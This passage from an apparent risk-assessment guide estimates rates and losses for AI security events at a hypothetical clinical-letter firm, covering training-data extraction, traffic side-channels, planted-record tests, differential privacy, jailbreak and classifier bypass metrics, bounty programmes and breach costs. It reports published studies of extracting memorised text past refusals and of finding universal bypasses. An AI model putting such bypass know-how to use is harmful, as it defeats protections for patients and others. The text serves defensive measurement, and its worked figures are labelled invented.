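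### Training-data extraction

In the standard test for extraction, testers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a training record and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. They usually have the model choose the most likely token at every step, so it always gives the same answer. Real services usually add some randomness to this choice, and users can try again.

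Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. If one sample reproduces the record with probability q, then

probability that the record appears at least once in n samples = 1 − (1 − q)^n

In one example, the standard test counted a text as safe because the correct token was the model's second choice at a single step. With random sampling, the chance of producing the text in one sample (q) was 16.2%. Six samples would have a 65% chance of revealing it, and 13 would have a 90% chance.

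The model's owner can calculate q, the probability that one sample reproduces a passage exactly, without generating thousands of samples. This takes one pass through the model, multiplying the probabilities it gives to each correct token. For a 50-token passage, q is 61% if every token has a probability of 99%, 7.7% at 95% and only 0.5% at 90%. A model can therefore give fairly high probabilities to the correct tokens in a note and still be very unlikely to reproduce it exactly. Counting only exact matches also understates the danger, because an attacker who recovers the correct diagnosis doesn't need the rest of the sentence.

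Hayes and colleagues let the owner decide which values are acceptable, but suggest that extraction should require more samples than an attacker could afford or a rate limit would allow. The example firm investigates accounts that request more than 1,000 letters a day. Someone requesting 900 a day for a month would get 27,000 samples. If q were 1 in 100,000, they would have a 24% chance of extracting the passage. If q were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 93%, so the firm's threshold, which was designed to catch competitors, would not protect a patient whose note the model had memorized that well.

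Records that are easy to identify as training data aren't necessarily easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues (2025) took the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked most likely to be in the training data, and 713 of them were. Extracting even the easiest of these with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 samples. So a company can't assume that the result of a membership inference test also covers extraction.

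Commercial models reproduce some training data. In 2023, Nasr and others used a simple, repetitive prompt to get past ChatGPT's safeguards and extract exact training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The table gives the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that each model reproduced almost word for word in one run.

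| Model | Share of the book | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so they warn against treating the table as a ranking. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less, and they had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorized. A famous novel probably appears in training data many times, in full and in quotations, whereas most patients' notes appear once. The results therefore give no extraction rate for clinical notes, but they show that refusals and output filters can fail to protect memorized text. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the method in September 2025 and found that it still worked on some of the systems three months later.

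### Prompt topics from encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper can sometimes work out what a user is discussing without reading the messages or querying the model. Many services send an answer a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. Different topics tend to produce different patterns of size and timing. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or trained classifiers on these patterns and could often pick out conversations on a chosen topic in traffic from 28 language models.

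The eavesdropper must be able to observe the user's connection, as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could. Services can make the attack harder by adding random padding or by sending several tokens together. The example firm can also send each discharge letter in one piece, since nobody needs to watch it appear word by word. That would still reveal the letter's approximate length, but an eavesdropper already knows that the hospital is requesting discharge letters, so the firm leaves this attack out of its estimate.

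### Testing with planted records

The example firm can estimate how many notes the model has memorized by planting notes of its own in the training data and trying to recover them. Security researchers call these planted records canaries. The coin-flip design that Banaei and colleagues used works well here because it selects the records used for training purely at random.

The firm writes 2,000 pairs of invented notes, matched by specialty and length. Each note contains an invented patient's name and an unusual but medically plausible diagnosis. Carlini and colleagues report that Feldman and Zhang showed some unusual records affect a model much more than typical ones. A test that used only routine notes would therefore probably underestimate the risk. The firm flips a coin to decide which note from each pair goes into the fine-tuning data. It inserts 500 of the chosen notes once, 500 twice,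 500 four times and 500 eight times. That adds 7,500 notes to the 2 million, or less than 0.4%.

After fine-tuning, the firm scores every note using the model's internal probabilities. It sets the threshold so that 1% of the 2,000 held-out notes exceed it, then counts how many planted notes also exceed it. At 0.1%, only two held-out notes would determine the threshold, so a reliable result would need far more held-out notes. For extraction, the firm gives the model the start of each planted note, including the patient's name, and calculates q for the diagnosis. It counts a note as extractable if 27,000 samples would have at least a 50% chance of revealing the diagnosis. The results below are invented.

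| Copies of each note | Identified as members at 1% false positives | Extractable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 of 500 |
| 2 | 11% | 0 of 500 |
| 4 | 34% | 3 of 500 |
| 8 | 70% | 40 of 500 |

Even if the firm can extract none of the 500 notes it inserted once, some real notes may still be extractable. Dividing 3 by 500, as with an incident record that shows no thefts, gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the extractable share. If real notes are as easy to extract as planted ones, up to 12,000 of the 2 million could be extractable. The firm could lower this bound by planting more notes, but even if it inserted 5,000 notes once each and could extract none, up to 1,200 real notes could still be extractable.

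Based on the table, removing repeated text before fine-tuning may also be a low-cost control. Hospital staff often copy text from one note into the next, so a patient with a long illness may have the same sentence in many notes. Removing these repeats would remove the cases that were easiest to extract in the firm's test. The firm has to search for repeated passages as well as identical notes, because a copied paragraph is often surrounded by new text.

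The test creates work for the firm even if nobody attacks the model. The firm has to plant the notes before fine-tuning starts, so it can't test a finished model without paying for another round of fine-tuning. It must also keep the list of planted notes secret and make sure nobody later mistakes an invented patient for a real one.

### What differential privacy guarantees

A planted-record test shows how well the attacks that the firm tried would work. Differential privacy limits every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the training procedure. For any two datasets that differ by one record, and any set of possible outcomes,

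probability of the outcome with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If the outcome is "the attacker concludes that the record was in the data", the left-hand side is the attack's true-positive rate and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

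At ε = 2 with negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.74% of members. Among the million people in the earlier example, it would flag 990 non-members and at most 74 members, so its precision would be no more than 7%.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

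At ε = 8, the formula gives an upper limit of 298%, which is above 100% and so doesn't constrain an attack. An attack on such a model might still fail, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. An assessor should therefore ask the supplier for the value of ε, because "trained with differential privacy" could describe a model in any row of the table.

The usual method limits how much each record can change the weights in any training step, then adds random noise. Jebreel and colleagues consider the guarantee meaningful when ε is 1 or less, but point out that the method takes much more computing power and makes the model less accurate. For the example firm, a less accurate model could omit a drug from a letter.

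The firm would also have to decide what counts as one record. If it applied ε = 2 to each note, the guarantee for a patient with five notes, the average, would weaken to ε = 10, which is not a useful limit. It would need to treat all of a patient's notes as one record, which requires more noise for the same ε. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning notes, not the base model's original training data.

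### When a model counts as anonymous

In the European Union, the likelihood of extraction also affects whether privacy law applies to the model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information. Some developers had argued that a model holds no personal data because it contains only numbers.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected this as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It told regulators to judge each model trained on personal data individually. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is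 reasonably likely to use. They can also look at the owner's documents and tests, including tests of how well the model resists membership inference and extraction.

The Board doesn't give a number for "insignificant". Its test is closer to the chance that an attempt succeeds than to an annual rate, since a model isn't anonymous just because few people have tried to attack it. If the example firm served European hospitals, its planted-record results would make a claim of anonymity hard to defend, because the model revealed the diagnoses in 40 of the 500 notes it was trained on eight times. The firm would do better to protect the weights as personal data. It would then have to include possible fines and the cost of notifying patients in its loss estimates.

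### The example firm's inference rate

The firm's scenario concerns extraction by someone with a hospital employee's login. Membership inference would be difficult through the firm's API, which returns only text.

The firm estimates that each of its 300 hospitals has a one in 1,000 chance per year of someone using a login for a sustained attempt, which gives 300 × 0.001 = 0.3 attempts a year. It counts an attempt as successful if the attacker learns at least one real patient's diagnosis from the model. The planted notes suggest that this is possible mainly for text that appears many times. The firm puts the chance that an attacker targets such text at 0.4. It then allows a 0.25 chance that the attacker knows enough of a note's opening to prompt the model and can tell a real diagnosis from a plausible invention. The chance of success is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so

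annual rate of inference attacks = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

That is about one successful attack every 33 years. All the inputs are invented, and a real firm would find few records to check them against, because a hospital employee's request for a letter looks much the same whether it concerns a current patient or one in the training data. If the number of attempts and the chance of success could each be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors were independent, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 4.7. The firm therefore uses a range of 0.006 to 0.14 successful attacks a year. Removing repeated text before the next round of fine-tuning should lower the chance of success, and the firm could measure the reduction with a new set of planted notes.

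## Bypass of safeguards and classifiers

A hospital employee who wants a forbidden answer from the example firm's model can try again after every refusal, and each try takes almost no effort. The firm therefore has to estimate both how well its safeguards resist a single try and how often persistent people succeed.

Attackers also bypass classifiers, such as those that detect fraud, malware or spam. The example firm's model is generative, but Vassilev and colleagues observe that predictive models, which include classifiers, still dominate industrial uses of AI.

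### Measuring what a classifier misses

The basic measure for a classifier is its miss rate, or false-negative rate:

miss rate = attacks the classifier lets through ÷ all attacks it receives

A classifier's miss rate is the number of attacks it missed divided by the total number of attacks, and both numbers include attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose a bank's classifier blocks 900 fraudulent payments in a month and customers report another 100 that got through (these figures are invented). The miss rate is at least 10%. If customers overlooked a further 50 fraudulent payments, it is 14%. Malware is harder to count than fraud because its victims may never find it.

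A company can estimate how many attacks its classifier missed by checking a random sample of what it let through. Suppose a spam filter blocks 98,000 spam messages and delivers a million other messages. Staff read 1,000 of the delivered messages and find two that are spam. That suggests the filter missed about 2,000 spam messages, or 2% of all spam. But with only two found, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the staff would need to read a larger sample to narrow the range.

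Tests on recorded attacks tend to make a classifier look better than it is, because recorded attacks can't adapt to its decisions. A fraudster whose payment is blocked, for example, can change it and try again. The company should therefore run a separate test in which people see the classifier's decisions and adapt to them. It should also report the false alarm rate alongside the miss rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero.

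### What an attack success rate depends on

The attack success rate is the usual measure for generative models, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it a standard metric across the literature. The rate is the share of attempts in a defined test that succeed, but researchers define "attempt" differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate usually reflects the share of goals achieved. A tester who gets one forbidden answer after 50 tries may therefore record one success out of one, instead of one out of 50.

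The choice of requests also affects the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found that many were innocuous, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and would be borderline in seven, so answering the other two should not count as a failure. Unusually difficult test prompts can also make the rate higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that attacker models wrote its fixed set of test prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models' low refusal rates on the set do not represent their performance on real traffic.

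Testers also differ in skill, budget and access. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unpublished prototypes, internal policy guidance and versions of the model without certain guardrails, and switched off some protections. An outsider would have none of these. The assessor needs to know which layers of protection were in place, too. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system card cover the model without the classifiers that protect it in production.

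Finally, somebody has to decide which answers count as successes, and this judge is often another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its errors change the result:

measured rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here c is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. It still measures a rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake the judges rarely made with other models.

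False successes matter most when real ones are rare. In an invented example, 1% of attacks succeed, and grading catches 90% of those successes but also counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. The measured success rate is then 5.9%, and most of the recorded successes are mistakes. A company that expects a low rate should have people check every recorded success.

A bypass can also make a model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Someone who gets past a safeguard may therefore get a wrong answer, which makes some harms less likely, although a wrong answer about drug doses could be worse than a correct one.

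### Repeated attempts

Suppose a company tests a model with 300 independent bypass attempts and none succeeds. By the same rule as for incident records with no thefts, the true success rate could still be about 1% per attempt. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

The 300 tests also have to be independent. If the company tried 30 requests ten times each, it has evidence about only 30 requests, and as many as 10% of similar requests might have a weakness that its tests missed.

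An average success rate doesn't show how the chance of success varies between requests. The table compares three models with the same average of 1% per try.

| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

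With the third model, repeating a request doesn't help an attacker, and the company could fix the problem by finding the few requests that get through. With the first, any request will eventually get through if the attacker keeps repeating it. Testers can tell these cases apart only by trying each request many times and recording the results for each one separately.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment on two Llama 2 models. Under most settings, about 20% of single tries succeeded. But when the settings made the model's answers more varied, a larger share of requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

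One attack can also look better than another because it had more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new method, which had 392 tries at each request, and 31% for an older one, which had a single try. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 160 requests from the earlier study unaltered, 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialized method in that study had achieved 88%, though with a different judge.

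OpenAI's system card gives a more recent result for repeated tries. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in outside content could redirect a model. The example firm faces this risk too, because its model reads clinical notes. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 tries was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% alone isn't enough to work out the chance of success in a single try, which would be 0.6% if every scenario were equally vulnerable and the tries were independent, but 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest.

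In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse matches Gray Swan's figure only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is a share of requests, while Gray Swan's is the chance of a success within 15 tries at a different kind of attack.

Real bypass attempts are rarely independent. Someone who has failed ten times may be asking for something the model will never provide, or may be learning from each refusal. People also share what works, so one user's discovery can quickly raise other users' chances of success.

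### Effort to first success

Because a success rate depends so much on the number of tries, testers should also report how much effort the first success took, such as the number of tries, the hours of work or the cost of the queries. An assessor can compare that effort with what a likely attacker would be willing to spend.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal bypass, one that works for a range of forbidden requests. It compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. Bypassing the first took 10 minutes, because the tester could use a weakness that was already public. Bypassing the second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer. It found a universal bypass for every system it had tested, so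 recording only whether a bypass existed would not have shown the improvement.

The improvement was uneven. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems, and UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, one model took about five hours to bypass on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests, because companies had concentrated on defending the first category. The example firm should expect its safeguards against questions about drug doses to last closer to 10 minutes, since nobody has put comparable effort into them.

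Expert hours are also becoming a less reliable measure of the effort an attack requires. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method of generating universal bypasses for the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs computing power more than expert time, so testers should report the cost of automated attacks as well as the hours people spend.

An estimate of the time needed to bypass a safeguard has to include the testers who gave up. Suppose five people test a model. Two succeed, after 8 and 20 hours, and the other three stop after 40 hours each. The successful testers took 14 hours on average, but that figure leaves out the 120 hours the others spent. Counting all 148 hours gives 74 hours per success, which is a better guide to the effort a typical tester would need, provided the chance of success stays about the same from hour to hour.

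### Bounty programmes for classifier safeguards

Some developers pay outsiders to look for bypasses. Anthropic has published the most detail about its programmes. These programmes test classifiers that check a language model's inputs and outputs, so a successful attack has to get past both the classifiers and the model's own refusals.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to test an early version of the classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model compared each answer with a checklist of technical details. In an estimated 4,720 hours (90% range 3,242 to 7,417), nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, although participants did extract some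 harmful information.

One reported bypass appeared to succeed at first because an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier was triggered. The example firm should therefore test its complete service rather than the model alone.

That early version also refused many legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it refused more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. The bounty result and the small increase in refusals come from different versions, so quoting them together would wrongly suggest that one system achieved both.

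Cunningham and colleagues later tested four designs using eight target questions. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Classifier that reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
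| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The production version's bypass rate is about a quarter of the previous generation's, but it is based on a single bypass. If the production version were no better, 198,000 attempts would still produce one bypass or none about 12% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a fourfold improvement. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards partway through the series.

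The one successful participant needed 30 hours, while all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure is more relevant to assessing the risk from a skilled attacker, because many of the other participants might never have succeeded.

The result also depends on who takes part. No bounty participant found a bypass of the two-stage version that got answers to all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, on a different model, UK AISI's experts also found a bypass that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

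Other programmes set different targets. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5, which ran from April to July 2026, offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat the safeguards on five biological questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). A success in OpenAI's bounty would not be equivalent to one in Anthropic's programmes, although both companies use the term "universal".

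### From test results to deployment

An attack success rate applies only to attempted attacks. If the example firm's 300 hospitals each request 100 letters a day, the firm receives about 11 million requests a year, almost all of them for ordinary letters. Multiplying that total by a test success rate of 1% would give an estimate of 110,000 forbidden answers a year, which is far too high.

A few persistent people can account for most of the successes. Suppose 100 users try to bypass a service's safeguards in a year, with a 1% chance of success per try. Ninety of them try once, and ten try 100 times each. The expected number of users who succeed at least once is 0.9 among the casual users and about 6.3 among the persistent ones. The company therefore needs to know how many persistent users it has, which no laboratory test can measure.

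Records from real use help only a little in estimating how likely a bypass is. Anthropic ran its production classifiers on real traffic for a month from December 2025, and they flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure shows how often the classifiers would interrupt users. It does not show how many users were attacking or how many succeeded, because it includes innocent queries flagged by mistake and leaves out every attack the classifiers missed.

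### The example firm's bypass rate

The firm counts only persistent attempts, in which someone keeps trying to get a forbidden answer for up to two hours. It searches its logs for users who repeated a request after several refusals and finds eight cases in the past year. The search would miss anyone who was never refused, so the firm raises its estimate to ten a year. It leaves out people who ask once and accept the refusal, which would matter if there were thousands of them.

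The firm then runs a test with the same unit. Twenty nurses and junior doctors, each with an ordinary hospital login, each spend up to two hours on a different forbidden question about drug doses. Pharmacists judge that five of the 20 got an answer that somebody could act on, so the firm estimates the chance of success at 25%. With so few testers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

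Most forbidden answers would not hurt anyone, because the user may be only curious, or a colleague may catch the error. The firm assumes that one in five leads to some harm to a patient:

annual rate of harmful bypasses = 10 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5

That averages one every two years. All the inputs are invented, and the last is the hardest to check, because a hospital investigating a wrong dose may never learn where the figure came from. If each input could be wrong by a factor of two and the errors were independent, the rate could range from about 0.15 to 1.7 a year.

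The firm originally planned to count every forbidden answer in this scenario and to treat harm to patients as part of the loss. It still records each forbidden answer it discovers and expects 2.5 a year from persistent users. But its annual rate now includes the one-in-five chance that an answer harms a patient, so it must next estimate the loss from a bypass that has caused such harm. If it included harmless answers in the average, it would count that chance twice and underestimate the expected annual loss by a factor of about five.

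## Estimating the size of the loss

The example firm has an annual rate for each of its four scenarios and must now estimate what one event of each kind would cost. The cost can vary widely between events of the same kind, from minor to ruinous, so the firm gives a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. One event in 20 should cost less than the low figure, and one in 20 more than the high figure.

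### Forms of loss

| Form of loss | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Investigation and repair | Specialists × days × daily rate, plus new equipment, software or training runs |
| Notification | People to notify × cost per person, plus legal advice |
| Fines and claims | Amounts that companies paid in similar cases × chance of having to pay |
| Lost customers | Customers who leave out of distrust × yearly profit from each × years they would have stayed |
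| Lost lead over competitors | Monthly profit due to the lead × months lost × probability that the thief competes |
| Harm to outsiders | People affected × harm to each, beyond what freely available models already allow |

Lost customers should be valued at the profit they brought in, not the revenue, because the firm no longer pays to serve them. The fines regulators have imposed in the past are a better guide than the legal maximum. Bills that thieves run up on stolen AI accounts belong to a separate scenario.

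Notification can involve several companies. The October breach at Fireworks AI exposed data belonging to Uber, one of its customers. According to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, the thieves got the driver's licence details of 7,870 people in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island alone. Both companies are notifying people, and Uber is also paying for credit monitoring. Like Fireworks, the example firm holds its customers' data, which in its case comes from hospitals. The hospitals might notify the patients themselves and bill the firm.

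### Development cost and the lost lead

The firm spent $4 million on fine-tuning its model. After a theft, it would still have the model and could go on selling letters to 300 hospitals, but it would lose the advantage of being the only company with that model. That advantage is worth much less than the development cost if rivals are about to catch up, and it can be worth much more if the model dominates a profitable market. Development cost measures what a thief saves, which helps in judging motive. It measures the owner's loss only if the owner has to spend the money again, for example because an intruder deleted every copy.

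The lost lead is a better measure:

loss = monthly profit due to the lead × months lost × probability that the thief competes

The monthly profit here is only the extra that the firm earns because no rival has an equally good model, whether through higher prices or additional customers. Suppose that is $200,000 a month, a theft would cost the firm four months of its lead, and there is an even chance that somebody uses the weights to compete:

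$200,000 × 4 × 0.5 = $400,000

The expected loss of $400,000 is a tenth of the development cost. It is an average of two outcomes, $800,000 if somebody competes and nothing otherwise, so a single theft is unlikely to cost $400,000. The criminal group in the firm's scenario is unlikely to start selling software to hospitals, but it could sell the file to a company that would, so the probability of competition must include that possibility.

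### How quickly a lead fades

A theft can't shorten the firm's lead by more months than the lead would otherwise have lasted. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight general-purpose models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It measured ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap on the index was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

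The result depends on what counts as catching up. When Epoch AI required an open model's score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. Even that may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers can't practise on, and leading companies don't always release their best models. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on private ones. The firm would lose $600,000 if the lag were six months and $800,000 if it were eight.

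The formula also assumes that the lead earns the same amount every month and that the thief can compete at once. Suppose instead that the extra profit falls steadily from $200,000 a month to zero over four months, and a rival needs two months to turn the stolen file into a product. By then the extra profit has fallen to $100,000 a month, and only $100,000 is still to come over the remaining two months. With an even chance that somebody competes, the expected loss is $50,000, an eighth of the original estimate.

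The example firm's lead may last longer than a general model's because it comes partly from clinical notes that other developers lack. In the firm's model-extraction test, doctors approved 12 percentage points more of its own letters than of those from a model built without its help. The firm can estimate how long its lead will last by repeating the test in three months with the newest free model. If the gap had shrunk to nine points, the firm could expect its lead to last about nine more months at that rate. Until then, it uses four months as its best guess and eight for a bad case.

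### What courts have awarded

Trade-secret cases show how much the estimated loss depends on the measure used. TriZetto sells software to health insurers, and its former subcontractor Syntel used TriZetto's trade secrets to compete with it for consulting work. The courts have seen at least five different amounts that might represent the damage.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Syntel's profit from the one customer at issue in the first trial | $0.8 million |
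| TriZetto's lost profit on an upgrade for that customer | $8.5 million |
| TriZetto's lost profits, including price cuts, according to the second jury | Nearly $70 million |
| Development costs that Syntel avoided, according to the first jury | $285 million |
| TriZetto's total spending on developing the software | Over $500 million |

In *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd. v. the TriZetto Grp* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out the $285 million award because TriZetto still had its secrets and was still profiting from them, and a permanent injunction had stopped Syntel from using them. At the retrial, TriZetto argued that it had cut its prices to keep major clients because Syntel was marketing itself as a cheaper alternative. A judge upheld the second jury's award in March 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages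 Approach in $70 Million Trade-Secret Verdict* (2026). The award covered price cuts for six clients and the effect of those cuts on what other clients paid. Counting only lost sales would have missed most of this loss.

Bloomberg Law's *Cognizant's Punitive Award in Trade Secrets Case Cut Again* (2026) reports that Syntel also owes roughly $140 million in punitive damages. That sum is meant to punish Syntel and doesn't measure TriZetto's loss.

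The appeals court left open the possibility of awards based on development cost when a theft effectively destroys the secret. Publishing a model's weights would come close to that, because an injunction can stop a known competitor such as Syntel but not thousands of strangers who have downloaded them.

Other US courts are more willing to use development cost. The Fifth Circuit upheld a $168 million judgment against Tata Consultancy Services, made up of $56 million in avoided costs and $112 million in exemplary damages, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in June 2026. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory* (2026), the Fifth Circuit doesn't require the owner to have suffered harm beyond the thief's gain, while the Second and Seventh Circuits do. But Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part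 2)?* lists the Seventh among the courts that still permit such awards. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Declines Solving Circuit Split on Awarding Avoided Costs* (2023) reports that in an earlier case against Tata, the Supreme Court left in place a $280 million award to a company that had suffered no economic harm.

An award based on development cost therefore reflects what a defendant might have to pay, which can be far more than the owner lost. The example firm also shouldn't subtract an award it hopes to win from its estimate, because litigation can last years (TriZetto has been in litigation since 2015) and a criminal group is unlikely to appear in court.

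In criminal cases, the loss that prosecutors can prove may be small. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stole trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. His lawyers argued for home confinement on the ground that Google had suffered no actual loss, MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months too lenient and gave him a day less than a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

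Ding also has to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Anthony Levandowski, who stole self-driving car secrets from Google, had to pay about $756,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). We can't tell from these restitution figures whether Google lost little in these cases or lost a great deal that nobody could prove.

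### Harm to outsiders

If criminals use a stolen frontier model, without its developer's safeguards, to break into other companies, those companies bear the losses. The developer pays only what courts, regulators or customers can make it pay.

Views differ on whether a developer's assessment should count harm to others. NIST's definition of magnitude includes harm to individuals and society, so an assessment that follows NIST has to count it. The economic argument for counting it is that a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. In an invented example, a theft has an annual rate of 1% and would cost the developer $50 million and everyone else $950 million. A control that costs $2 million a year would halve the rate. It would save the developer 0.005 × $50 million = $250,000 a year, so the developer wouldn't buy it. But it would save society as a whole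 $5 million a year, which is more than its $2 million cost.

The case against counting harm to society is mostly practical. An estimate of that harm might be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and adding it to the company's own losses would make the total useless for setting a budget or buying insurance. Opponents can also argue that the thief, and whoever misuses the model, are more to blame than the developer. These are good reasons to report the two totals separately, but not to leave one out, because a reader will probably take a missing figure for zero.

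The harm depends on what people can already do with models they can download for free. If a free model is just as useful to criminals, the theft gives them nothing new. The relevant quantity is the difference:

added harm = (monthly harm with the stolen model − monthly harm with the best free model) × months until free models catch up

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If criminals could do an extra $30 million of damage a month with a stolen model, they would do an extra $180 million over six months, or about half that if the stolen model's advantage over open-weight models shrank steadily. If open-weight models were only one month behind, the same theft would add at most $30 million.

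This calculation can be far too low for an unreleased model, which may be further ahead than any model Epoch AI can score. It also leaves out harm that continues after free models catch up, such as an epidemic started with a stolen model's help. Harm also doesn't always grow smoothly with ability. As in the Zero Energy test, a defence may suddenly fail against a slightly newer model, so a lead of a few months could occasionally determine whether an attack succeeds.

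The example firm's model adds almost nothing to what criminals can do, because it drafts discharge letters and anyone can download the model it started from. The outsiders at risk are the firm's patients. Next to each dollar estimate, the firm records how many patients an event could affect and what it would reveal about them, but it doesn't put a dollar value on a disclosed diagnosis.

### Breach-cost surveys

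Surveys offer a check on these estimates. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives the best-known average, $4.99 million per breach. Averages for particular groups differ widely.

| Group | Average cost of a breach |
|---|---|
| All organizations in the survey | $4.99 million |
| Organizations in the United States | About $11.5 million |
| Organizations in the United Kingdom | £3.13 million |
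| Financial services | $6.3 million |
| Energy | $5.2 million |
| Model inversion attacks | $6.07 million |
| Prompt injection attacks | $5.89 million |

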